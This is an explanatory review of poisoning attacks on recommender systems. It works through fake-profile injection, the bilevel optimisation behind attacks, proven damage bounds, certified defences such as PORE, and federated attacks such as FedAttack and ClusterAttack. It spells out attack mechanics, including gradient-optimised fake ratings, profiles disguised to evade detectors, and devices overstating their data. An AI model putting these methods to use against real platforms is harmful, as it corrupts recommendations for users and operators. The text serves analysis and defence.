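# Availability, replication and unnoticeability: the long-term impacts claimed for poisoning attacks on recommender systems

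## How recommenders are poisoned, and the three impacts claimed

A recommender system is software that predicts which items (such as films, products, songs or news stories) a person will like and shows them the ones with the highest predictions. In a poisoning attack, someone adds fake users, ratings or clicks to the data the system learns from, so that its recommendations serve the attacker. Researchers have studied such attacks for more than twenty years, at first mostly calling them "shilling", after the shill, an accomplice who poses as a satisfied customer.

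*Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 31 published attacks, lists three "general, long-term impacts" of poisoning: availability, replication and unnoticeability. Availability roughly means that the system loses accuracy and falls under the attacker's control, replication that the attacker copies the system, and unnoticeability that the attack goes unnoticed. How far these claims hold depends on how recommenders learn.

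### Learning from a table of ratings

Most of the research concerns collaborative filtering, which works from the recorded behaviour of many users and needs no knowledge of what the items are. Take four people who rate films out of five:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chloe | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 1 | ? | 2 |

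Dev has not seen Film C. To predict his rating, a neighbourhood-based system finds users whose ratings resemble his and averages their ratings of the film, giving closer matches more weight. Dev and Ana agree on every film they have both rated, so a system that uses only his nearest neighbour predicts that he would give Film C a 4, as she did.

Matrix factorisation gets there another way. It gives every user and every film a short list of numbers, a vector, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Two numbers each are enough for this table. Film A gets (2, 0), Film B (0, 2), Film C (1.5, 0.5) and Film D (0.5, 1.5), while Ana gets (2.5, 0.5), Ben (2, 2) and Chloe (0.5, 2.5). Ana's rating for Film C comes out as 2.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 4, which matches the table, and the other known ratings match too. Dev's three ratings fit the same vector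 as Ana's, so his prediction for Film C is again 4. Nobody types these numbers in. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them until the squared gaps between predicted and recorded ratings add up to as little as possible. (Real tables have millions of rows and mostly empty cells, and the fit is never this neat.)

Suppose someone registers two accounts, copies Dev's ratings into both, and has each give Film C a 1. The neighbourhood method now finds three perfect matches for Dev instead of one, so its prediction drops from 4 to (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2. With matrix factorisation, if the system refits only the vector for Film C, the best fit moves to about (0.70, 0.88) and Dev's prediction falls to about 2.2. Ben's predicted rating for the film also falls from 4 to 3.2, and Chloe's rises from 2 to 2.6, though the attacker may not have been interested in either of them.

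The calculation treats the two invented accounts the same way it treats Ana's. Collaborative filtering is useful because anyone can contribute, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that an operator cannot know in advance how much data will arrive or how it should be distributed. But relying on agreement among users also gives some protection. Nguyen and colleagues note that an attacker may fool an image classifier by changing a single pixel, whereas attacking a recommender typically takes many planted entries. The two fake profiles did so much damage in this example because they made up a third of all the accounts.

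### A problem with two levels

An attacker who wants to plan the best fake profiles runs into a circle. The effect of the fake ratings depends on the trained model, and the trained model depends on the fake ratings. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write this as one optimisation nested inside another. Let D stand for the real data, D′ for the injected data and θ for the model's parameters, which in the example are the vectors:

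- Outer level: choose D′ to maximise the attacker's gain, given D, D′ and the trained parameters θ*.
- Inner level: θ* is whatever θ minimises the training error on D and D′ together.

The platform solves the inner problem for the attacker every time it retrains. The attacker controls only the outer one.

The nesting takes a lot of computation because the recommender must be retrained to test each candidate set of profiles. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) gives an exact solution and verifies it on a synthetic dataset, then uses two approximations because the exact method takes too much time and computing power. A faster shortcut treats the model as fixed while the attacker chooses the data, which the review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) classes as single-level optimisation. But fake ratings act only through retraining, so an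 attacker who leaves it out can misjudge their effect. When an experiment reports damage, it is worth checking that the experimenters retrained the recommender on the poisoned data before measuring anything.

Retraining also separates poisoning from tampering with an input after training. Someone who doctors a product listing so that a trained model ranks it higher changes that result but not the model. Nguyen and colleagues call this an adversarial attack and describe its effect as temporary. They also distinguish poisoning from profile pollution, in which the attacker alters a real user's browsing history to distort that person's recommendations. Pollution usually depends on a web security hole called cross-site request forgery, where a browser sends requests that its user never intended, so it is hard to carry out on a large scale. A poisoned model can serve altered recommendations to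 many people over a longer period, which is presumably why the impacts are called "long-term".

### Knowledge, budget and aim

Researchers make very different assumptions about what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the prediction function, its parameters and the whole history of ratings. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as some of the data or the general type of model. An attacker who cannot see the real system may train a surrogate model that behaves like the target and use it to plan the attack.

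Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, admit that the white-box assumption of complete knowledge "seems extreme" but defend it as a way to assess how a system would stand up to a highly motivated attacker. That is a fair defence, and it means that results like theirs describe a near-worst case and are a poor guide to what an ordinary fraudster can do. *Spattack* (2025) criticises several attacks for requiring all or a large part of the interaction history, when in practice such data are sparse, scattered across places or private.

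An attacker has reason to limit both attack size, the number of fake users, and profile size, the number of ratings entered under each. Real people rate only a few items, so a very long profile looks odd, and large numbers of fake accounts tend to share traits that give them away. Wang and colleagues remark that researchers often set the number of controlled users at 1% of the original dataset, which they consider a substantial expense. On a service with ten million users, that would mean 100,000 accounts. *IndirectAD* (2025), tested on four public datasets with three recommender models, reports better exposure for a promoted item with fake users at ratios as low as 0.05%, which would be 5,000 accounts on the same service.

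An untargeted attack is meant to worsen recommendations in general, which might suit a rival platform. A targeted attack is meant to promote or demote chosen items, which suits a seller who wants more exposure for a product. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes the usual goal as registering a few fake accounts to get the target items recommended to as many users as possible.

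Nguyen and colleagues define the untargeted aim formally in two ways. The first is to find the smallest set of fake ratings after which no prediction equals the recorded rating. Taken literally, almost any working recommender meets this condition before an attack, since a prediction of 3.9 does not equal a rating of 4. The second is to maximise the prediction error, and this is the version experimenters can use. For targeted attacks, they distinguish crude promotion, which skews the ratings so heavily that it is easy to detect, from a more careful variant in which the attacker wants the system to stay accurate, and so promotes the target while leaving all other recommendations intact.

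### Two ways of keeping score

The standard measure of rating error is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. If Dev would really give Film C a 4, the poisoned refit raises the RMSE for that film from 0 to about 1.4 stars over the four real users. Over all sixteen cells of the table, the RMSE rises only to about 0.7, because the predictions for the other three films have not changed. In a catalogue of ten thousand films, an attack on one film would barely change the RMSE over the whole catalogue.

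It also matters which two sets of ratings a study compares. Comparing predictions with true ratings measures accuracy, while comparing predictions before and after the attack measures only how much they changed, which is not necessarily harm. If a system predicted 2 stars for a film that the user would give 3, and now predicts 4, the prediction has changed by two stars but is still off by one. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes how Li and colleagues formulate the aim of degrading the whole system, which is by the total change in predictions for items that users have not rated. A large total suggests harm, but it still has to be checked against users' real preferences.

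Hit rate at k is the share of users whose top k recommendations contain a given item. If 300 users out of 10,000 find a certain film in their top ten, its hit rate at 10 is 3%. When that film is the attacker's target, a rise in its hit rate means the attack has promoted it successfully. Experimenters also use hit rate to test ordinary accuracy. They hold back an item that each user chose and check whether it appears in that user's list, so a fall in hit rate means accuracy has dropped. Of the studies Nguyen and colleagues cover, nearly two-thirds use hit rate and more than two-thirds use MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Much of what researchers know about poisoning therefore comes from one kind of film data.

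### The three impacts

The definition of availability has two steps. First, the attacker injects fake users, which makes the model less accurate. Then, according to Nguyen and colleagues, the weakened model "will ultimately serve as a backdoor" and help the attacker to "obtain complete control over the system". The definition gives no mechanism by which the first step would lead to the second. In machine-learning security, a backdoor normally means hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present. A model that has only become less accurate has no trigger. If it became so inaccurate that it recommended films at random, it would be useless to both the attacker and its owner.

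Replication is the impact claimed for black-box attackers, who are less able to damage the system but may reverse-engineer it, copy it and exploit the copy. Other researchers call this model extraction. Unnoticeability means the injected data preserve important characteristics of real data, so conventional defenses generally miss them and the damage continues.

Nguyen and colleagues infer from their table of 31 attacks that two-thirds focus on availability, which would be about twenty, and that one-third both attack the system and replicate it. They give no share for unnoticeability. They judge the impact of replication to be "much more severe" because the attacker gets both a manipulated system and a clone that could compete with it.

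That ranking has very little support. Nguyen and colleagues base it on a 2013 survey by Khan and colleagues of node replication attacks in wireless sensor networks. For the related claim that black-box attacks do less harm to availability, they cite a 2008 paper by Amir and colleagues on Byzantine replication, a technique for keeping copies of a service consistent when some of the servers misbehave. Neither work is about copying a recommender. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they made no quantitative comparison of the attacks they review. The severity claim may still be true, but it is a judgement and nobody should cite it as a finding.

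The one-third count also needs caution, because attackers who simulate a target system do so mostly to derive fake profiles for injection, as Nguyen and colleagues themselves observe. A surrogate that is good enough for that purpose may still be far too crude to run a competing service.

A more basic difficulty is that the three impacts are different kinds of thing. Lost accuracy harms the platform and its users. A copy of the recommender is stolen knowledge. An outsider might obtain it through queries alone, without injecting a single rating, and the original could go on working as well as ever. By the survey's own definition, that would not be a poisoning attack. Unnoticeability is a property of an attack paired with a particular detector, and an attack can be perfectly unnoticeable and achieve nothing. Concealment gives an attack more time, and Wang and colleagues argue that the longer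 malicious data go undetected, the more damage they can do.

### What "availability" means here

"Availability" has an older meaning in computer security, where it is defined alongside confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can see it, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data or the system, and availability means that users can reach the service when they need it. The textbook attack on availability is flooding a website with traffic until it collapses. If poisoning makes a shop's recommendations terrible, customers can still use the shop, so by these definitions the attack has harmed integrity rather than availability.

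Machine-learning researchers had already broadened the term "availability" before 2024. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* describes an availability attack on collaborative filtering as one that maximises error until the system is unreliable and useless. The attacker can use two weights to balance this goal against an attack on integrity. In this usage, untargeted attacks are attacks on availability, while promoting chosen items is an attack on integrity. Copying a model would fall under confidentiality, but unnoticeability does not correspond to any of the three terms.

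Nguyen and colleagues stretch the term again by including control under availability, which probably explains an apparent inconsistency in their figures. They report that targeted attacks dominate the field and that only a small portion of published strategies consider untargeted ones, yet they classify two-thirds of the same attacks as focused on availability. These figures are hard to reconcile if availability means overall accuracy, especially since some targeted attacks deliberately preserve accuracy. GSPAttack, one of the attacks in the table, counts as successful only if accuracy on non-target items stays high. Nguyen and colleagues probably counted almost any manipulation of the output as an attack on availability. It is clearer to use the word for whether recommendations stay accurate enough to be useful, and to consider control separately.

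### Five questions that evidence can answer

The definitions then come down to four questions, and the phrase "long-term" adds one more:

1. Does injected data lower the accuracy of recommendations for real users?
2. Does the loss of accuracy give the attacker control of the system?
3. Can an outsider build a working copy of the recommender from its outputs?
4. Do fake profiles that preserve the statistics of real data defeat detectors?
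5. How long does each of these effects last?

How long an impact lasts is a separate question, because retraining does not guarantee that it will persist. The platform may find and delete the fake accounts, and even if it doesn't, new real users can dilute their effect. Suppose that four more people with Dev's tastes join the small film service and each give Film C a 4. Dev now has seven perfect matches, and the neighbourhood prediction rises from 2 to about 3.1 with both fake profiles still in place. A stolen copy goes out of date as tastes and catalogues change. An attack that one detector misses may last only until the platform installs another.

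No single kind of evidence covers all five. A mathematical bound applies to every attack within its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented, so it can rule out damage in a way no experiment can. But a bound may also be loose, allowing for more damage than any real attacker could cause.

Offline experiments do show damage. The researcher plays both attacker and platform on a stored dataset, which makes cause and effect clear but also lets the researcher decide what the attacker knows and how many accounts the attacker controls. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) is typical in that it introduces a new attack and reports that it outperforms earlier ones. People who design an attack tend to test it where they expect it to work, so such results are better evidence that such damage is possible than that it is common. In many of these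 experiments, the researcher also poisons the data once, retrains once and measures once, which can't show how long the effect lasts, however large it is.

In query experiments, the natural measure is agreement at k, the share of items that two models' top k lists have in common. High agreement shows that the copy imitates the original's lists at the time of the test, but does not show that anyone could run a business on it. Detection tests have a similar limit, because a profile that evades the detectors in one study might still be caught by others.

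Evidence from working platforms is realistic in a way the other evidence is not, but it has a selection effect because platforms can only report the attacks they caught. A truly unnoticeable attack would leave no record, so we can infer little from the lack of documented cases about how many there have been.

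## Mathematical limits on the damage fake profiles can do

To prove a limit on damage, a researcher has to choose a measure of damage and a cap on the attacker. Without a cap, little can be proved, because an attacker who can register unlimited accounts can eventually outweigh all the real users. The published proofs differ a lot in both choices, and most of their weaknesses come from these choices.

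### A fixed budget of distortion

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, measure distortion, which is how far fake profiles move a system's predictions. They consider a new user who rates products one after another. Before each rating, the system predicts the probability of every rating the user might give. Yan and Van Roy use Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the prediction based on honest data alone with the one based on honest and fake data together, then average the result over the first n products.

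Their main theorem covers algorithms they call linear. If fake profiles make up a share r of all profiles, then

distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1 / (1 − r))

An algorithm is linear if training it on two datasets together gives the average of what it would learn from each one separately, weighted by their sizes. If 10% of profiles are fake, a linear system's model of its users is 90% what it would learn from the real profiles and 10% what it would learn from the fake ones.

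The bound follows from this in two steps. For any series of ratings that a new user might give, the mixed model assigns at least (1 − r) times the probability that the honest model would, because the fake part can only add probability. The divergence between the two models over the whole series is therefore at most ln(1 / (1 − r)). That divergence is the sum of the divergences for the separate products, so their average is at most ln(1 / (1 − r)) / n.

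The total distortion an attacker can cause therefore has a fixed limit, however many products the user rates. If the fake profiles lead the system to predict that she will hate a film, but she loves it, her rating is evidence for the honest model, and the system gives that model more weight in its next prediction.

Yan and Van Roy convert the bound into a limit on the root mean square (RMS) shift in predicted ratings, which is √(ln(1 / (1 − r)) / 2n) on a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale of one to five stars, the limits work out as follows:

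| Fake share of profiles | 1 product | 10 products | 22 products | 100 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 2.35 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Yan and Van Roy give the example of a 10% share of fake profiles and 22 products. For a system that only predicts "like" or "dislike", the RMS limit also caps the average loss of accuracy, so a system that is right 80% of the time without fakes would still be right about 75% of the time with them. They suggest a platform could ask new users to rate 21 products before it recommends anything. This suggestion goes slightly further than the theorem, which limits the average over all the products so far and not the next prediction in particular.

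The theorem is strong in one respect. It holds even if the attackers coordinate, know the algorithm, and have read every honest rating. But it has assumptions that a real service may not meet:

- The fake share stays below some known figure. On a service with free registration, nobody can promise that.
- The imagined user's ratings follow the honest model's own predictions. If that model is wrong about real people, a small distortion doesn't mean accurate recommendations.
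- The user has rated a fair number of products. The first column of the table is what a newcomer gets.

The bound also applies only to linear algorithms, though a further theorem extends it to algorithms that become linear as the data grow, which Yan and Van Roy call asymptotically linear. This theorem assumes that honest and fake profiles are drawn independently from two fixed distributions, so it does not cover an attacker who studies the honest profiles and writes fakes to match them. Yan and Van Roy do not prove either theorem for matrix factorisation in general, but they note that some related methods based on principal component analysis are asymptotically linear under certain assumptions about the data.

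### Why nearest neighbours do worse

Nearest-neighbour methods are not linear, and Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which one of them never recovers from an attack. All the honest users like every odd-numbered product and dislike every even-numbered one, but most leave some pairs of products unrated. The attacker adds one fake profile for each honest one, so half the profiles are fake. Each fake profile copies the honest profile's ratings and fills the gaps with the opposite of the user's real preferences.

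A new user who shares the honest users' taste starts rating products. For each odd-numbered product, the system finds three equally large groups of perfect matches: honest users who rated it 1; their fake twins, who also rated it 1; and fakes who rated it 0 where their honest twins left it blank. Those blanks don't count toward the prediction. The system therefore predicts 2/3 instead of 1 for every odd-numbered product, no matter how many the user has already rated.

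The system gets the even-numbered products right, so the RMS distortion stays at 1/(3√2), or about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a linear algorithm with the same share of fakes, the distortion limit is below 0.24 at seven products and falls to 0.06 at a hundred. The example is artificial because it requires one fake profile for every honest user and complete knowledge of the honest users' ratings, but it shows that the limit for linear algorithms can't hold for neighbourhood methods in general.

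Yan and Van Roy tested the theory on ratings from Netflix. They used 4,000 people as honest training data and 1,000 others as new users, and added enough fake profiles to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. The fakes gave the highest rating to half of the 500 films and plausible random ratings to the rest. A linear algorithm and an asymptotically linear one stayed below the bound throughout, while a nearest-neighbour algorithm with ten neighbours far exceeded it. Its distortion shrank as users rated more films, unlike in the constructed case, but stayed well above that of the other two. Yan and Van Roy tested only one attack pattern, and they acknowledge that none of their algorithms could compete with Netflix's own for accuracy.

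### Making raters earn their influence

A bound that depends on the share of fake profiles guarantees little for a small service, where a few hundred accounts might be a large share. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a method, the Influence Limiter, that needs no assumption about how many raters are honest. It works by keeping a running account of how much each rater has helped.

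When a user rates an item, the system records how much that rating changed its prediction for another user, the target. If the target later rates the item too, the system can calculate how much the change improved or worsened the prediction. Someone who merely repeats what the system already predicts earns no credit, because the prediction doesn't change. Similarly, traders in a prediction market profit only by moving the price in the right direction.

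The limiter then restricts each rater's next change so that it can do no more harm than the good the rater has done so far, plus a small starting allowance of c/n. The platform chooses n, the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand, and c, the total damage it will tolerate. If c is 1 and n is 100, each new account can do at most 0.01 units of harm before it has done any good. An attacker can behave well for a while and then use the influence gained to do more harm, but each account's net damage never exceeds 0.01, so a hundred accounts can do at most 1 unit of net damage in total.

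This protection also reduces the influence of honest newcomers, because the system gives little weight to their ratings until they have a record. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information it discards from each genuine rater is at most on the order of log(n/c). If c stays at 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand only doubles this amount. The loss is also a fixed amount per rater, so it matters little for someone who rates thousands of items, but someone who rates five might never have any influence.

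Resnick and Sami also prove that any recommender with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Some will guess correctly a few times, and the system can't distinguish them from well-informed raters, so it must limit the influence of both for equally long. The loss grows without limit as n does, so a recommender that could withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to ignore every rater.

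Resnick and Sami acknowledge a gap in the definition of damage. The limiter counts only a rating's immediate effect on the current prediction. In collaborative filtering, a rating also changes which users the system treats as similar, and therefore affects later predictions about other items. An attacker who knows the algorithm can plan for those delayed effects, which the bound doesn't include.

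Later work on reputation systems obtained a different kind of guarantee. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a protocol whose worst-case loss per user does not depend on the number of users. The guarantee holds simultaneously for every group of honest users, including groups with incompatible tastes, so a low average loss cannot conceal high losses in a minority group. However, the protocol helps people decide whether to interact with one another, which is quite different from ranking ten thousand films.

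### Guaranteeing part of the list

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) again deals with recommendation lists, but is not limited to linear algorithms. Its method turns any existing recommender into one with certified robustness, meaning a proof that some number of items will stay in a user's list as long as there are at most e fake accounts. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system and each fake account rates the whole catalogue.

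PORE relies on the fact that a small random sample of users probably contains no fakes. It draws many samples and trains a separate recommender on each. Each recommender votes for items for the users in its sample, and the items with the most votes for a user make up that user's final list. In a small example from Jia and colleagues, one fake profile changes an ordinary system's top recommendation for two of four real users. PORE instead trains on samples of two users each. One of the affected users gets two votes for the original item from samples without the fake and one vote for a different item from the sample with it, so PORE still recommends the original item.

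The guarantee comes from counting samples. Adding fake profiles removes no votes, because every sample of real users can still be drawn. It only creates new samples, and the proof pessimistically assumes that the attacker controls every vote from a sample that contains a fake.

Suppose we want to certify that at least three films a user likes will stay in her top ten. If fewer than three stayed, at least eight other films would have to take places in the top ten, and each would need at least as many votes as the third-placed film among those she likes. The attacker has to split the new votes among these eight. If there are too few new votes to lift all eight that far, at least three of her films will stay. Her certificate is the largest number of films that passes this test.

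Nobody can train a recommender on every possible sample, so Jia and colleagues train 100,000 of them and estimate the vote shares, with at most a 0.1% chance that any user's certificate is wrong. Sampling takes a lot of computing time but has little effect on accuracy. On MovieLens-100k, a dataset with 943 users and 1,682 films, 33.3% of the items in PORE's top-ten lists matched users' held-back ratings, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender of the same type.

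The certificates themselves are weak. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, reran PORE on MovieLens-100k and compared it with their own method, which deletes users and individual ratings at random, trains on what remains, and combines the votes. The table gives certified precision, the share of a top-ten list that is guaranteed to match the user's held-back films:

| Method | No fakes | 3 fakes | 5 fakes | 10 fakes |
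|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORE, rerun by Lai and colleagues | 0.203 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Lai and colleagues' method | 0.209 | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.018 |

Without fake profiles, a list of ten recommendations contains about two matching films. With three fake profiles, PORE guarantees an average of only about 0.5 matching films per user. With ten fake profiles, which is roughly 1% of the users and a common number in attack experiments, the guaranteed average falls to 0.15.

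These certificates are loose, partly because the proof assumes that a single fake among 200 sampled users completely controls the result. They therefore do not show that ten fakes would ruin the recommendations.

Lai and colleagues get their better figures by assuming that each fake account rates at most ten items. The average user in MovieLens-100k has rated 106, so the guarantee would not cover a fake profile of ordinary length. Jia and colleagues' algorithm needs clean ratings to compute a certificate, but a platform that knew which of its ratings were clean would have little need for one. They also note that the certificate may drop to zero when fakes are a large fraction of users, such as 49%.

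Lai and colleagues' certificate appears to be the strongest available for recommenders as of late 2026. The newer *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) analyses why adversarial training, in which the system is trained on deliberately disturbed data, reduces recommendation error under poisoning. The analysis uses a simplified "Gaussian Recommender System", in which the initial item vectors are drawn at random from a roughly normal distribution. It doesn't certify that any particular recommendation will survive an attack.

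### Why one item can still gain a lot

The main bounds for recommenders all add up or average the damage over many items, so they may not capture the damage from an attack that promotes just one. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that their average gives no guarantee for any individual product. They write that the worst distortion of any product might be a reasonable measure if there were one manipulator with one product to promote, but they chose the average because a platform doesn't know how many manipulators it has or what they want.

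With a 10% share of fake profiles, the theorem allows an average shift of 0.2 stars over 22 products, or a shift of 0.9 stars in one product and none in the other 21. Even a much smaller shift can matter, because a recommendation list depends only on the order of the predictions. If 50 films have predicted ratings between 4.40 and 4.50 for some user, raising one of them from 4.40 to 4.51 moves it from last place in that group to first.

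Near-ties of this kind are probably common. At the time, Netflix was offering a million dollars to anyone who could reduce its prediction error from 0.238 to 0.214 on the scale from 0 to 1. Yan and Van Roy suspect that such a small improvement was worth so much because many films have similar predicted ratings. The distortion of 0.05 in their example is about twice that improvement.

A very small share of fakes doesn't remove the problem. At 0.05% of users, the lowest ratio at which *IndirectAD* reports greater exposure for a promoted item, the theorem would hold a linear system to a shift of about 0.06 stars even over a single product. That is a tight limit on error, but in a crowded part of the ranking it might still be enough to get an item onto many lists. (The *IndirectAD* experiments did not test the attack against the fraud and bot detection that a commercial platform would run.)

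The Influence Limiter has a similar gap, because it limits only net damage. Suppose an account has improved the target's predictions by a total of 0.30 units through honest ratings of other films. It can then do up to 0.31 units of harm by promoting a single bad film. The net damage is only 0.01 units, so the guarantee holds even though the seller got the promotion they paid for.

PORE's guarantee fails against an attacker promoting a single film because of how PORE counts votes. The attacker can give that film all the new votes, whereas pushing every film a user likes out of her top ten requires lifting ten others past them, which splits the new votes ten ways. With samples of 200 users on MovieLens-100k, at least one of three fake accounts would appear in about 51% of the samples that vote for any given user. In the worst case the proof allows, those three accounts could put the attacker's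 film at the top of everyone's list.

Jia and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work, and say that a certificate against them would need to cap how many real users are recommended the target item. No such certificate seems to exist yet.

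## Offline experiments on lost accuracy

A bound gives only the maximum possible damage, so researchers run offline experiments to find out how much an attacker can really do. Li and colleagues set the pattern for experiments on matrix factorisation in 2016. Earlier attackers had filled in fake profiles by rules of thumb, such as entering random ratings, without taking the algorithm under attack into account. Li and colleagues instead use optimisation to find the fake ratings that would change the system's predictions most.

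### The objective and its gradient

The attacker adds a fixed number of fake users, each of whom can rate a limited number of items on a fixed scale. For an attack on availability, Li and colleagues define the damage as

damage = sum of (prediction after the attack − prediction before it)²

over every pairing of a real user with an item that the user has not rated.

Trial and error would be hopelessly slow here, since a hundred fake users with 20 ratings each give the attacker 2,000 numbers to choose. A gradient is much quicker, because it gives, for every fake rating at once, how much the damage would change if that rating went up slightly. It is the product of two parts:

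- how much the model's vectors change when a fake rating changes
- how much the damage changes when the vectors change

The effect of the vectors on the damage is ordinary calculus, since every prediction is a product of two vectors. The effect of a rating on the vectors is harder to calculate, because the vectors come out of a training process. Li and colleagues get around this with a condition that holds when training has finished. At that point, no small change to an item's vector v can improve the fit, which means that

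λv = Σ (rating − u·v) u

The sum runs over everyone who rated the item, u is each rater's vector, and λ is the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the vectors small. The equation expresses v directly in terms of the ratings, so the attacker can calculate how v would change if one rating changed, without retraining.

The answer is approximate, because the calculation treats the honest users' vectors as constant when in fact retraining changes them too. Li and colleagues therefore retrain before every new step, in a procedure called projected gradient ascent:

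1. Start with random ratings of randomly chosen items.
2. Train the recommender on the real and fake ratings together.
3. Calculate the gradient, and move each fake rating a little in the direction that increases the damage.
4. Cut back any rating that has gone off the scale (this is the "projection"), then return to step 2 until the ratings settle.

### Two fake ratings against ten honest ones

The equation is easier to follow if every vector has length one, so that each user and each item has a single number. Suppose every user's number is fixed at 1 and the regularisation is also 1. The condition then reduces to

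v = (sum of the ratings) / (number of ratings + 1)

Li and colleagues use a rating scale from −2 to 2. If ten honest users each rate a film 1, its value is 10/11, or 0.91, which is also the rating the system predicts for anyone who hasn't seen it. If two fake users then each rate it −2, the sum drops to 6, the number of ratings rises to 12, and the prediction falls to 6/13, or 0.46. Each real user who hasn't rated the film adds (0.91 − 0.46)², or about 0.20, to the attacker's total. The gradient follows directly, since lowering a fake rating by one point lowers the prediction by 1/13.

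Real training would also refit the fake users' own numbers, and this can ruin the attack. If the two fake users have rated nothing else and each gives −2 to a film with a value of 0.91, the number that best explains each of them is about −1, which means their taste is the opposite of everyone else's. The system then treats their dislike as a reason for the others to like the film. Refitting the film gives it a value of 14/13, or about 1.08, which is higher than before the attack.

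The fake users can do harm only if they have other ratings that make them resemble the honest users. Suppose each fake user also gives a rating of 1 to each of 20 other films, all of which have a value of 1. The fake users' own numbers are now about 0.83, and the target film's value falls to about 0.54. This restores most of the damage, but it depends on ratings of films that the attacker may not care about.

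### Change is not the same as error

Li and colleagues tested the attack on a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. They compared it with a uniform attack, in which fake users rate random films at random. The optimised ratings produced a higher RMSE than the random ones. A disguised variant, whose fake profiles imitate real users, also produced a higher RMSE than the random ratings but raised it slightly less than the undisguised attack. The RMSE was also slightly lower when the attacker also aimed to keep one film's ratings down. They found a similar pattern with nuclear norm minimisation, a method that penalises the complexity of the whole completed table. They ran that test on only 1,000 users and 1,700 films because the method takes more computing power.

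The RMSE here measures change from the clean model's predictions, not error against true ratings, so it is weaker evidence of lost accuracy than it appears. It is also the attacker's objective on another scale, so an attack designed to maximise that objective should also produce a high RMSE. The experiment confirms that the optimisation works, but doesn't show how much worse the recommendations became.

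The size of the shift in predictions limits how much the model's accuracy can change. Suppose a clean model's typical error is 0.9 stars and an attack shifts its predictions by a typical 0.3 stars. The poisoned model's typical error must be between 0.6 and 1.2 stars. If the shifts are unrelated to the clean model's errors, it is about 0.95 stars, only about 5% worse.

The average also includes many predictions that no user would ever see. The 138,000 users and 27,000 films form about 3.7 billion pairs, and only about 0.5% of these have recorded ratings. A shift in the prediction for a user's 20,000th-ranked film counts as much as the same shift for the top-ranked film.

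### Attacks through users' devices

Experiments on federated recommenders come closer to measuring lost accuracy, because they compare the recommendations with users' actual choices. In a federated system, people's ratings and clicks stay on their own devices. The server sends the current model to a random group of devices, each device calculates how the model should change to fit its owner's data, and the server averages these updates to produce the next version. An attacker who controls some of the devices can give them false data or send the server invented updates. Researchers call the second method model poisoning.

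The best-known untargeted attacks on these systems date from 2022. *FedAttack* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses only false data. These recommenders learn from pairs of items, one the user chose and one the user didn't, and adjust their vectors until the chosen item scores higher. On a malicious device, FedAttack labels the items closest to the user's tastes as rejected and the items furthest from them as chosen. The device then calculates its update in the normal way.

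*Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents ClusterAttack, which manipulates the update itself. It sorts the items into groups and sends updates that pull the vectors in each group together. Items with nearly identical vectors get nearly identical scores, so their order in the ranking becomes almost arbitrary. To make the updates harder to spot, the attack keeps their size within the normal range.

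*UA-FedRec* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2022) attacks news recommenders, which compute a vector for each article from its headline. Malicious devices send updates that push the vectors of similar articles apart and pull those of dissimilar articles together. The server gives more weight to updates based on more data, so these devices also overstate how much data they have. In one of the datasets, the average user has about 3 training examples, but each malicious device reports about 12, so its update counts nearly four times as much as the average user's.

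The table shows the results when the attacker controls 1% of devices and there is no defence. NCF is a neural-network version of collaborative filtering. BERT4Rec and SASRec are sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of the earlier ones. NRMS and LSTUR are news recommenders.

| Attack | Recommender | Dataset | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAttack | NCF | MovieLens-1M | Hit rate at 5 | 1.35% | 1.24% |
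| FedAttack | BERT4Rec | MovieLens-1M | Hit rate at 5 | 5.50% | 5.11% |
| ClusterAttack | Matrix factorisation | MovieLens-1M | Hit rate at 5 | 3.55% | 2.45% |
| ClusterAttack | SASRec | MovieLens-1M | Hit rate at 5 | 10.81% | 6.55% |
| UA-FedRec | NRMS | MIND (news) | AUC | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| UA-FedRec | LSTUR | MIND (news) | AUC | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The hit rates count only honest users. The test is hard because the recommender has to place the last film each person rated in the top five out of more than 3,000. In the NCF test, it did so for about 81 of the 5,980 honest users before the attack and about 74 after it. Using 5% of devices, FedAttack reduced the same hit rate to 1.09%, a loss of nearly a fifth.

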